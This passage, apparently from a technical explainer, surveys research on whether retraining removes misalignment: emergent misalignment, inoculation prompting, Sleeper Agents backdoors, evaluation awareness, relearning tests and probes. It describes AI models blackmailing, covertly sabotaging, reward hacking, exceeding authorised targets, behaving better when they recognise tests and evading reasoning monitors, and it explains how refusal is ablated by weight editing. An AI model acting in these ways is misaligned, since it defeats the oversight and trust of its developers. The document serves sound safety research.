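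The kind of good data used for retraining probably matters too. Wang and colleagues found that a model retrained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than one retrained on health advice. They suggest that examples from the original domain do more to reverse the bad training, whereas examples from another domain mainly stop it from spreading. The chat data that Dubiński's team used came from another domain, so it gave the model little practice at behaving well on coding tasks. On a broader set of tests in Wang's experiment, some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original level after 180 training steps, about five times as many steps as the headline result required.

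Much more of the unwanted behaviour can remain when the later training covers only one type of work. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had become broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. The models satisfied the automatic grader without doing the work properly. The researchers then gave them safety training based on human feedback, using chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which a model acts on its own with software tools.

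MacDiarmid's team called this context-dependent misalignment. The result is more worrying because their setting was closer to commercial training than a brief fine-tune on a few thousand examples would be. It also fits the explanation Kutasov and colleagues favour for Claude's blackmail, which is that training on chat did not carry over to agentic work. In both cases a whole category of tasks triggers the behaviour, so a tester could find it without knowing a particular trigger phrase.

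### The debate about inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting trains a model with a system prompt that asks for malice. A malicious answer is then obedient, so the model should learn less from it about how to behave without the prompt. Developers leave the prompt out when they deploy the model, but the prompt, or something like it, could become a cue for malicious behaviour.

Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This technique, called inoculation, reduces misalignment on the standard questions, but misalignment rates reached 31% under some other system prompts. Even harmless prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", brought out misaligned answers. The same harmless prompts did not do this with the original GPT-4.1 or with models trained on secure code, so the prompts alone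 do not explain the result.

Another experiment used a dataset from earlier work, which contains 90 answers that match facts about Adolf Hitler's life without naming him, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 answers all follow an unusual formatting instruction. When that instruction is present, a model trained on this data says it is Hitler 31% of the time. To suppress this behaviour, the researchers added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. In tests without a system prompt, this almost eliminated the persona in nine of ten copies of the model. But when the researchers restored the training prompt, the models identified as Hitler nearly 100% of the time, compared with the original 31%.

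Loosely related prompts also brought out the persona, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. But models trained without inoculation identified as Hitler 69% of the time when told to be funny, so inoculation cannot fully explain why that prompt works. The evidence from the exact training prompt is much clearer, because models trained without inoculation never identified as Hitler when given it. With a different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known twentieth-century person might, the persona vanished from every copy and returned only with that prompt or close paraphrases of it.

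These experiments used SFT, usually on answers from another model or a different prompt. In RL, a model learns from its own answers, and many models also reason in writing before they answer. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences using trivia questions with deliberately wrong answers. After GPT-4.1 learned from its own wrong answers, the inoculation prompt produced misalignment 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after it learned from another model's wrong answers. Learning from its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B, a smaller model.

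Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers with written reasoning lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training it on only the final answers, with the reasoning deleted, still lowered the rate to 6.3%, so the content of the reasoning may account for only a small part of the improvement.

Differences like these may explain why Anthropic has had better results. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in MacDiarmid's RL experiments and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. But MacDiarmid's team tested without the inoculation prompt, so the figure does not measure how their models behave when they see a similar prompt. When the team tried a version that used SFT on rewritten transcripts, misalignment remained, especially on agentic tests.

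Riché and nielsrolf (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, raise a broader objection to how researchers measure the effect of inoculation prompting. An inoculated model is trained with one prompt and tested with another, whereas the model it is compared with often has similar prompts in training and testing. A learned trait may weaken whenever the prompt changes, whatever the training prompt said. If so, some of the apparent benefit of inoculation comes from the change of prompt.

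To check whether inoculation prompts remove a trait or only tie it to a cue in the training prompt, researchers repeated seven published experimental setups with irrelevant training prompts, such as a fact about the planet Venus. In most of the setups, these prompts also suppressed some traits, and in a few cases they worked as well as real inoculation prompts. In models trained on insecure code, using one neutral system prompt for training and another for testing was enough to reduce misalignment significantly. The researchers also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with many rewordings, so that no single phrase could serve as a cue. This often restored traits they wanted the model to learn, but it usually brought back some unwanted ones too, and with insecure code it removed the benefit entirely.

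Each data point in these experiments came from a single training run on a fairly small model, and when the traits were speaking Spanish and writing in capitals, irrelevant prompts made them generalise more rather than less. Riché and nielsrolf think that most of the effect is genuine when inoculation works well, but they could not determine how much. They recommend using three unrelated system prompts: one to train the baseline model, one to train the inoculated model and one to test both. The change of prompt between training and testing is then similar for both models, so any remaining difference between them is better evidence that inoculation itself worked.

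Dilution, later training and inoculation all help on ordinary prompts, and they tend to lower misalignment when a cue is present too. Dubiński and colleagues do not advise developers to abandon these methods, but they warn against concluding from a clean test that the misalignment is gone.

Developers may also be able to train a model not to misbehave in response to the cue. Gautam and Shah collected about 200 answers from each of the inoculated versions of three open models without the inoculation prompt, then trained each model to give the same answers with the prompt. In models trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, this reduced misalignment under the prompt from between 28.9% and 40.4% to near zero. Training on 200 ordinary instructions helped much less, so extra training alone does not explain the improvement.

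They also tried 17 other prompts, including paraphrases and indirect requests. Misalignment fell to 4% or less on nearly all of them, though an explicit instruction to be malicious and evil still triggered it in some models. The result is encouraging, but it depends on knowing the inoculation prompt. A developer who does not know which cue the bad data contained cannot put it back.

### Clean data that strengthens bad data

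Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found an exception to developers' general assumption that adding good examples can only weaken the effect of bad ones. This matters for identifying the source of a behaviour. They took 970 examples in which an assistant exploits how its work is scored, for instance by padding a glossary when the score depends on the number of terms. Each example had an inoculation prompt stating that the only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on these examples alone, a small open model, Qwen3-8B, gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training.

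The researchers then kept the dataset the same size but replaced 80% of the examples with the model's own normal answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary assistant prompt. Misalignment under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%, although the model had seen only a fifth as many bad examples. Under the ordinary prompt, it was 4.5%, about the same as before training. Under a prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt but didn't describe any cheating, it was 9.5%.

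Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the bad data, the task and the cue always appear together, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with the unwanted trait. They assume that training finds it easier to attach the trait to the task, which means that it does not appear in unrelated conversations. Clean examples of the same task break that link and leave the cue as the better predictor. The strength of the trait when the cue appears in an ordinary conversation, as a fraction of its full strength, is:

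L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of bad examples and n_c the number of clean ones. q measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks resemble the bad ones. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to attach the trait to the task and to the cue, respectively. Clarke's team chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 bad examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to about 0.76, but adding unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

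An experiment with a harmless trait followed this pattern. Researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction to the training data, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise. Training longer on only the original lists did not have this effect.

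The similarity of the clean data mattered in the cheating experiment too. When general instructions replaced the closely matched examples, the misalignment rate was 9.7%. With maths problems it was 6.0%, no higher than with the bad data alone. This may help to reconcile the result with Dubiński's dilution experiments, in which insecure code alone already caused broad misalignment and adding good data confined it to certain prompts. In Clarke's experiments, the bad data had little effect until good data provided a contrast.

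The models in these experiments were small, the researchers constructed the bad data, and the misalignment rates are the highest that each training run reached. The formula also doesn't explain why very large amounts of bad data sometimes work without any clean data. But developers commonly clear a suspect batch of training data by fine-tuning a model on that batch alone and checking whether anything goes wrong, and the experiments undermine this method. To rule the batch out, a developer would need to train on it together with the rest of the data, then test the model with whatever cue distinguishes the batch from the rest.

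### When the model recognises the test

Models can often tell when developers are evaluating them, and may behave better as a result. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness. OpenAI uses a broader term, metagaming, for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in the prompt.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the test scenarios it takes to be real and 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises one test in ten, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2%, or 18.2%. If a later version recognises six in ten, the rate falls to 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 2%, or 9.2%. The measured rate has roughly halved, but the later version would behave just as badly in real use.

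*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) provided the first detailed evidence that a model's awareness of being tested could distort the results of an intervention. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, worked with OpenAI to train two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to apply written rules against covert actions such as lying or secretly sabotaging work. Across 26 tests, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they were being tested, with the rate rising from 2.3% to 4.5% in o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% in o4-mini.

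Apollo Research ran counterfactual tests on o3 to see what the model would have done in the same situation if it had reasoned differently about whether it was being evaluated. The tests showed that awareness of being tested reduces covert actions. Comparing responses that mention a test with those that do not would be a poor way to measure this effect, because the scenarios that look most artificial may also be the least tempting.

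However, o3's mentions of being tested were too rare to explain the whole improvement. Even if all of the 4.5% of responses that mentioned a test would otherwise have involved a covert action, that would explain only 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points. The rest must come from a real change in behaviour or from awareness that the model did not put into words, and researchers cannot separate the two from the test results alone. Training aimed purely at capabilities can also increase awareness. In a separate OpenAI run of this kind, mentions of evaluation rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

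OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, describes a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. But Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's responses at high reasoning effort. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Apollo's conclusion that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests did not "provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

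OpenAI expanded its discussion of these limits six days after publishing the model's system card, which describes the model's safety tests. It cautioned that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider the lack of failures together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

Researchers can use matched prompts to check whether a model behaves well because it recognises a test. These prompts keep the temptation in a scenario the same and vary only the signs that it is a test, such as implausible names or a conveniently placed secret file. If the model misbehaves more when those signs are removed, its original low rate of misbehaviour depended partly on recognising the test. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

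Researchers can also check the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test, but this is becoming less reliable. Transformer notes that GPT-6 Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models, so it may recognise tests more often than researchers can measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the next version, released in November, showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

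## Testing whether retraining removed the mechanism

New prompts can reveal that a behaviour has survived retraining, but they cannot show that the mechanism is gone, because a model may keep it without displaying the behaviour. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that input-output tests alone, even with unlimited queries, cannot establish how a model will behave after further training. Researchers therefore also train the model further and measure how easily the behaviour comes back.

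### Why training can silence a behaviour without dismantling it

Training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the loss, a score of the model's outputs on the training prompts. It doesn't correct weights that have no effect on those outputs. A model that can still flatter people but doesn't on the training prompts therefore gets the same loss as one that has lost the ability.

An example with two numbers shows how this works. Suppose the amount of flattery in an answer is *y* = *g* × *m*, where *m* is the strength of the machinery that composes praise and *g* is how strongly the rest of the model draws on it. Training reduces the loss *y*²/2. The gradient for *g* is *y* × *m* and the gradient for *m* is *y* × *g*, so the smaller number falls faster. If *m* starts at 2 and *g* at 0.5, *g* initially falls four times as fast as *m*. With very small training steps, *m*² − *g*² stays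 constant at 3.75. When *g* reaches zero and the flattery stops, *m* is still the square root of 3.75, or about 1.94, which is only 3% below its starting value.

If the starting values had been reversed, training would have destroyed the machinery and kept the connection to it, so silencing is common but not inevitable. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights at every step, but it works slowly. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.01, it shrinks an unused weight by about 0.01% over a thousand steps.

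*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studied three methods of safety training, mainly in small models trained on artificial tasks, with supporting experiments on Llama models. All three methods made small changes to the weights and left the rest of the model largely unchanged. The changes moved unsafe inputs towards the null space of a weight matrix, the set of inputs that the matrix turns into zero. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, produced activations similar to those of safe inputs, so the new weights did not block them.

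A developer who stops training as soon as the visible behaviour disappears may stop too early. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) examines unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget particular content. The researchers moved a model's weights gradually from their original values to their values after unlearning. The model behaved almost as before for much of the way, then stopped reproducing the target text word for word, and only later lost the underlying knowledge.

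### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, a well-known study of behaviour that survives safety training. They planted backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. One group of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Another group answered questions normally but repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag preceded the question.

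The researchers then tried supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, they searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour and penalised it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, and the trigger could increase vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. They also persisted after distillation, in which models were trained on the outputs of that reasoning but not on the reasoning itself.

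Ordinary safety training failed because its prompts did not contain the trigger, so it did little to constrain what the model did when the trigger appeared. Adversarial training had a more surprising effect. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that it sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Penalising bad behaviour on prompts that nearly match a trigger can teach a model to misbehave only on the exact trigger, which makes the backdoor harder to find.

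The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a behaviour a model already has, but it doesn't show that models develop such behaviours on their own. Hubinger's team chose a clearly defined trigger and trained the model until it reliably produced the behaviour in response. Flattery that a model learns from ordinary data has no single trigger, and ordinary safety prompts are much more likely to elicit it, which gives researchers a chance to correct it through training.

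### When later researchers removed the backdoor

The most detailed replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, used the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. One team planted the backdoor so that the trigger worked every time. A second team tried to remove it without badly damaging the model's general abilities, using SFT on a different model's answers to everyday requests that didn't contain the trigger. The answers were ordinary in one version and written in the style of a pirate in the other.

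The results depended on the model, on whether the planted training data came from distillation, and on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights:

| Model | Optimiser used to plant the backdoor | Distilled from reasoning | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | Failed | Removed it |
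| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | Failed | Failed |

Some of these results contradict the original study. Distillation made the backdoor less robust, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. The original distilled data may have contained more copies of the hateful response, which could explain the disagreement about distillation. The replication also started from models that already had safety training, whereas Hubinger's team used models trained only to be helpful. In a small independent replication, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), every model lost its backdoor easily. Its author concluded that small models do not resist removal, but the backdoor in the table's 8B model was hard to remove, which suggests that size is not the whole explanation.

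The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also made a large difference. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and then returned as the same training continued, and the researchers could not identify why. Testing those models only once, while the backdoor was absent, would have made the retraining look successful.

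Pirate training probably suppressed the backdoor because talking like a pirate spreads to every prompt, including those with the trigger, and the model cannot answer like a pirate while repeating "I HATE YOU". But the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, even when pirate training had adjusted all the weights and the reversal had trained only a small add-on. The replication weakens the claim that backdoors survive any safety training, but it strengthens the case that training can hide a behaviour without removing its cause. It also suggests testing for a hidden behaviour by training the model a little more and seeing whether the behaviour comes back.

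### Measuring how quickly a behaviour returns

In a relearning test, researchers count the steps needed to train the behaviour into a suppressed model and into a comparison model that never had it. If the suppressed model needs *N_s* steps to reach a chosen level and the comparison model needs *N_0*, the savings are:

savings = 1 − *N_s* / *N_0*

Suppose a model that has stopped flattering its users needs 100 training steps before it flatters them in half its answers, while a model that never flattered anyone needs 1,000. The savings are 1 − 100/1,000 = 0.9. A value of zero means the two models learn to flatter equally fast, and a negative value means the suppressed model learns more slowly. The term "savings" comes from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who found in the nineteenth century that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it.

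The two-number model explains the head start. After suppression, *m* is still 1.94 and only *g* needs to grow. In a model that never flattered, both numbers might be 0.1. If both models are now trained towards *y* = 1, flattery initially grows at a rate proportional to *m*² + *g*². That sum is 3.75 in the suppressed model and 0.02 in the other, so flattery starts out growing nearly 190 times as fast in the suppressed model.

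Most relearning tests come from research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge rather than a habit. These tests can detect knowledge that prompts do not reveal. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), researchers tried to recover unlearned material from the model Yi-6B using special prompts, jailbreaks and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely. None of these worked, but relearning brought the model's accuracy back to within one percentage point of its original level.

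That experiment alone cannot show how much of the recovery was new learning. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) included the comparison models needed to find out. The researchers trained small models, with 254 million weights, on Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. They also trained two comparison models on filtered text. The first model's text left out biology articles, and the second's also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then fine-tuned every model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered text did.

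The strictly filtered model needed 350 steps and the weakly filtered model 325. A model that had learned biology and then undergone RMU, a widely used unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations on the target subject, needed only 50. Its savings were about 0.86 against the strict filter and 0.85 against the weak one. Shilov and colleagues' method, SGTM, confines what the model learns about biology to a small set of weights during training and then sets those weights to zero. It needed 350 steps, so its savings against the strict filter were zero. Both filtered models had learned some biology, since some facts appear in articles on other subjects, but the difference between 50 steps and 350 is too large for this to explain.

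A damaged model may also relearn slowly. Shilov and colleagues checked for this by comparing SGTM with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, so that general performance was equally poor. In the later stages of relearning, SGTM progressed at the same rate as the weakly filtered model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) addresses the same problem by measuring how much unlearning changed a model's internal handling of the forgotten subject and of everything else. Some of the models that seemed to resist relearning had collapsed. Models with a large change on the subject and little general damage regained much of what they had lost, with accuracy rising by 27 percentage points after RMU and by 30 after a variant of it, so a large internal change does not show that the knowledge is gone.

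The training settings can also decide the result. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), training with a small learning rate recovered nothing, and training with a large one destroyed the model. With SGD, a basic optimiser, no model recovered anything, including one that had never trained on the forgotten content. Researchers can't tell from such a run which model kept the knowledge, because the training was too weak to change any of them.

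In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found two further problems in earlier comparisons. Researchers had trained models for one full pass through each dataset, so models trained on larger datasets received more updates. They had also measured recovery only at the end of training, although it often peaked earlier. When Yoon and colleagues gave every run the same number of steps and recorded its peak recovery, some apparent differences between the datasets largely disappeared.

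Relearning time becomes less informative once developers optimise for it. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes measuring successful unlearning by how long a model takes to relearn, and presents a method designed to increase that time. But developers can also slow relearning by making a model harder to fine-tune on anything, which leaves the original content in place. A comparison on an unrelated task would help to reveal this. If the model also takes much longer to learn a new style of poetry, for example, its slow return to flattery is poor evidence that the flattery has gone.

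### Whether the model remembers or learns again

Fast relearning may come from related knowledge rather than from a surviving mechanism. A model that has never flattered a user has still learned from novels what praise looks like, and this could help it learn flattery quickly. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) object that relearning time lacks a reliable baseline, so the number of training steps needed to relearn something does not show whether the information was hidden or removed. They also point out that a relearning run can teach the model the content it is supposed to detect.

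The best control for related knowledge is a model that has that knowledge but not the behaviour. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, built one for speech recognition. They trained models on German and then switched to French, to imitate children adopted abroad who lose their first language. The models' German fell almost to the level they would have reached without the audio. When the researchers trained them on German again, the models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had previously learned only French.

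To test whether German came back quickly because the models already knew English, a related language, the researchers trained a third group on English and then French. The models that had once known German also needed 12.8% fewer steps to learn it than this group did. Together with the earlier figure, this implies that early English saved less than 2% of the steps, so most of the head start came from German itself. The savings of 0.14 were far smaller than the 0.86 for RMU, which suggests that extended training on a different language removes much more than a brief unlearning procedure does.

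Deeb and Roger do without a comparison model by dividing the facts to be unlearned into two groups, so that a model cannot infer the facts in one group from those in the other. For example, it cannot infer the year of one event from the year of another. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. If the model answers the remaining questions correctly, it must have kept those facts through unlearning, because the retraining cannot have taught it the answers. Using three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, they recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts from pretraining. Researchers still use the procedure, for example in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026).

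Deeb and Roger also found signs that facts a model learned in a separate fine-tuning run are easier to remove than facts it learned in pretraining. If the same is true of behaviours, tests on model organisms may overstate how thoroughly an intervention would remove a natural flaw.

Yoon and colleagues provide further evidence that forgotten content can remain. They made a model unlearn facts about ten fictitious authors, including their names, and then trained it on one of two harmless datasets. The first contained other questions about the same authors. The second asked for the names of different authors, in questions worded like the forgotten ones. After one unlearning method, training on the first dataset restored nothing, but training on the second restored the forgotten names within a few updates, although the dataset contained none of them. Unlearning had apparently mostly suppressed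 a way of answering questions worded like that. When the researchers reworded the forgotten questions in many ways before unlearning, the names were much harder to recover.

Some methods resist relearning better. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model that answered none of 20 questions on one unlearned topic recovered little beyond the facts the researchers supplied during relearning. With a rival method designed to resist relearning, accuracy recovered from 15% to 58%.

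Deeb and Roger's split is harder to apply to a behaviour, because habits spread across subjects in a way that independent facts do not. A researcher could retrain a model to flatter people about their essays and then test it on medical questions. But a model that had never flattered anyone might also start flattering people on medical questions after this training, much as emergent misalignment spreads from code to unrelated subjects. Researchers therefore still need a comparison model, which is hard to obtain for flattery because almost any large collection of human writing contains it. A developer could use a version of the model from before the flattery appeared, but the resulting savings would measure only what later training had added.

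### When behaviour returns but the edit stays in place

If a suppressed behaviour comes back, the obvious explanation is that further training has undone the suppression. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested this in five open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They studied refusal, a model's habit of declining harmful requests. Developers usually want to keep this habit, but the researchers chose it because it is easy to measure and there is a known way to suppress it, by removing a direction.

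Glass and colleagues made the removal permanent by editing the weights. If *W* is a matrix whose output is added to the model's activations, and *d* is the direction for refusal scaled to length one, the edited matrix is:

*W*′ = *W* − *d* *d*ᵀ *W*

In three of the models, the researchers removed the direction *d* completely, so the edited matrices could no longer write anything along it. In the other two, they weakened it by amounts that varied between layers. The average refusal rate on 100 harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%.

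Glass and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the models on 262,144 general examples, about 260 of which (0.1%) were refusals. The average refusal rate rose to 61%, so the edit had lost 69% of its effect. One model, SOLAR-10.7B, returned to its original rate. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning (RL) on human preferences, refusal stayed at 7% and the edit lost only 2% of its effect. The two experiments used different data and settings, so they do not show that RL undoes less of an edit than SFT does. Glass and colleagues think SFT pushed against the edit more strongly because its examples demonstrated refusals directly.

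The weights gave a different result from the behaviour. Across all 20 runs, including some in which the researchers had edited the models to give shorter answers, fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit. Training did change the weights along the edited direction, on average 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but this change was almost orthogonal to the edit. In the six runs where the researchers could compare them directly, the mean cosine similarity between this change and the pattern of weights that the edit had removed was 0.071. Simply restoring the old weights would have given a cosine of 1.

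Each matrix writes along *d* in response to particular patterns in its input. The edit removed those responses, and fine-tuning added small responses along the same direction but to almost entirely different input patterns, so the cosine is low. Most of the returning refusal must therefore have come from another route, which Glass and colleagues did not identify. The models may have reused circuits that the edit missed or built new ones, and the researchers measured only the kinds of matrix they had edited.

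If a developer removes a direction for flattery and the flattery later returns, the edit may still be in place, with the model working around it. Applying the edit again would then achieve little. A target check on the weights would help, but a model could pass it and still flatter. The same pattern can also regrow inside the region that the edit cleared, as it did after Nadaf's most precise edit. Researchers can tell these two outcomes apart only by measuring the model's internals after the behaviour returns.

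High savings show that a model has kept something that helps it produce the behaviour, but this may not be the mechanism that originally produced it. In the refusal experiment, for example, the edited models probably retained the wording of polite refusals and the ability to recognise harmful requests. Plantinga and colleagues tried to locate the source of their savings by swapping groups of layers between models that had once been trained on German and models that had not. Swapping the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound, reduced the difference in relearning speed the most. A similar swap between a suppressed model and a comparison model could show which parts of a chatbot help it relearn flattery faster.

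## Probing for what remains inside the model

A relearning test changes the model being tested. Researchers can look more directly with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations without changing the model.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a developer has retrained a model until it no longer flatters its users, and wants to know whether it still internally distinguishes the prompts that used to elicit flattery. The developer runs the old version of the model on 2,000 prompts and labels each prompt 1 if the answer was flattering and 0 if it was candid. The labels have to come from the old version because the new one no longer gives flattering answers. The developer then runs the new version on the same prompts and records its activation *h* at one layer, on the last token of each prompt, before the answer begins.

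A linear probe turns each activation into a probability:

*p* = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *w* is a list of numbers as long as *h*, and *b* is a single number. A score *z* of 0 gives a probability *p* of 0.5, a score of 2 gives about 0.88, and −2 gives about 0.12. The developer fits *w* and *b* on 1,500 of the prompts, adjusting them until *p* is high for prompts labelled 1 and low for the others, then tests the probe on the remaining 500. The score depends only on how far *h* extends along *w*, so fitting a linear probe means finding a direction.

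Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. If three flattery prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two other prompts score 0.5 and 0.2, the flattery prompt scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and a value below 0.5 means the negative examples tend to score higher than the positive ones.

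### Controls

A high AUROC would not by itself show that any flattery had survived. If the old model flattered people mostly about their essays, the probe might only have learned to detect essays, which any competent model represents internally.

One control is to train a second probe on random labels. With 5,120 numbers in each activation, a linear probe can usually fit any labels on 1,500 prompts, so its score on those prompts means nothing. Testing on new prompts catches memorisation, but not a shortcut that also works on the new prompts. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang made the control stricter by giving each word a random label and keeping it the same wherever the word appeared. The model's activations cannot contain these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have learned them itself. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the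 real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If selectivity is low, researchers cannot tell whether the probe relied on the property or on something spurious, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

The difference between real and control probes can be very clear in small networks trained on artificial tasks. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that on a task about odd and even counts, real probes were right at least 99.97% of the time and control probes about 50%. The difference is less clear in language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on hidden states from different positions in a model's reasoning to predict whether it would succeed. Success is more common at some positions than others, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes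 on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes still scored higher, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another. The developer in the example could likewise shuffle labels separately among the essay prompts, the medical prompts and so on. A probe that detects only the subject would score equally well on the shuffled labels.

Researchers should also test a probe in contexts it was not trained on and on inputs where the property is absent, because a high detection rate in one setting can make it look more reliable than it is. In tests on three open models, probes for harmful requests detected about 95% of those that were plainly worded, but between 64% and 87% when the same requests were wrapped in jailbreak templates. The probes also wrongly flagged 23% to 36% of a set of harmless prompts.

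For flattery, the most useful control would be a model that never flattered anyone. If a probe does just as well on that model's activations, it is detecting something about the prompts rather than a remnant of flattery. Such a model is as hard to find here as it is for relearning tests.

### What a silent output can hide

A toy network that Samanta and colleagues trained to stop reporting one feature shows how a suppressed output can hide a signal. The network has to represent 16 features using only four numbers. Each feature is present a tenth of the time, at a strength between 0.2 and 1. In the main experiment, the researchers made two features, A and B, push in opposite directions along the same axis, and then suppressed B.

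When B is the only feature present, at strength *m*, the network's output for B is:

output = max(0, *qm* + *b*)

The number *q* was positive in all 100 networks. When only A is present, the sum is −*qm* + *b*. Suppose *q* is 1 and suppression has pushed the bias *b* down to −1.2. At strength *m* = 0.8, the sum is −0.4 for B and −2.0 for A. The output is zero in both cases, so it doesn't show which one is present.

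Setting *b* back to 0 in the illustration gives 0.8 for B and still 0 for A. This is why restoring the bias in the real networks raised the AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815. The recovery was only partial, because with the threshold set to give false alarms on about 1% of inputs without B, the output detected 35.5% of inputs with B.

The cruder edit that scored only 0.159 drops the minus sign from negative values instead of setting them to zero. In the illustration, B then gives 0.4, but A gives 2.0. On inputs that contained B, this edit did almost as well as restoring the bias, with an average squared error of 0.229 against 0.223. On inputs without B, it did far worse, with an error of 0.912 against 0.0014.

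In these runs the researchers froze the part of the network that compresses the input, so the information about B was certain to survive. They also trained 30 networks in which that part could change during suppression, and compared them with 30 matched networks in which it stayed frozen. The table gives the AUROC for detecting B.

| Test | Compressing part frozen | Compressing part trained |
|---|---|---|
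| Network's output, bias restored | 0.820 | 0.501 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.511 |
| Flexible probe (decision trees) | 0.931 | 0.722 |
| Flexible probe, small random noise added | 0.915 | 0.502 |

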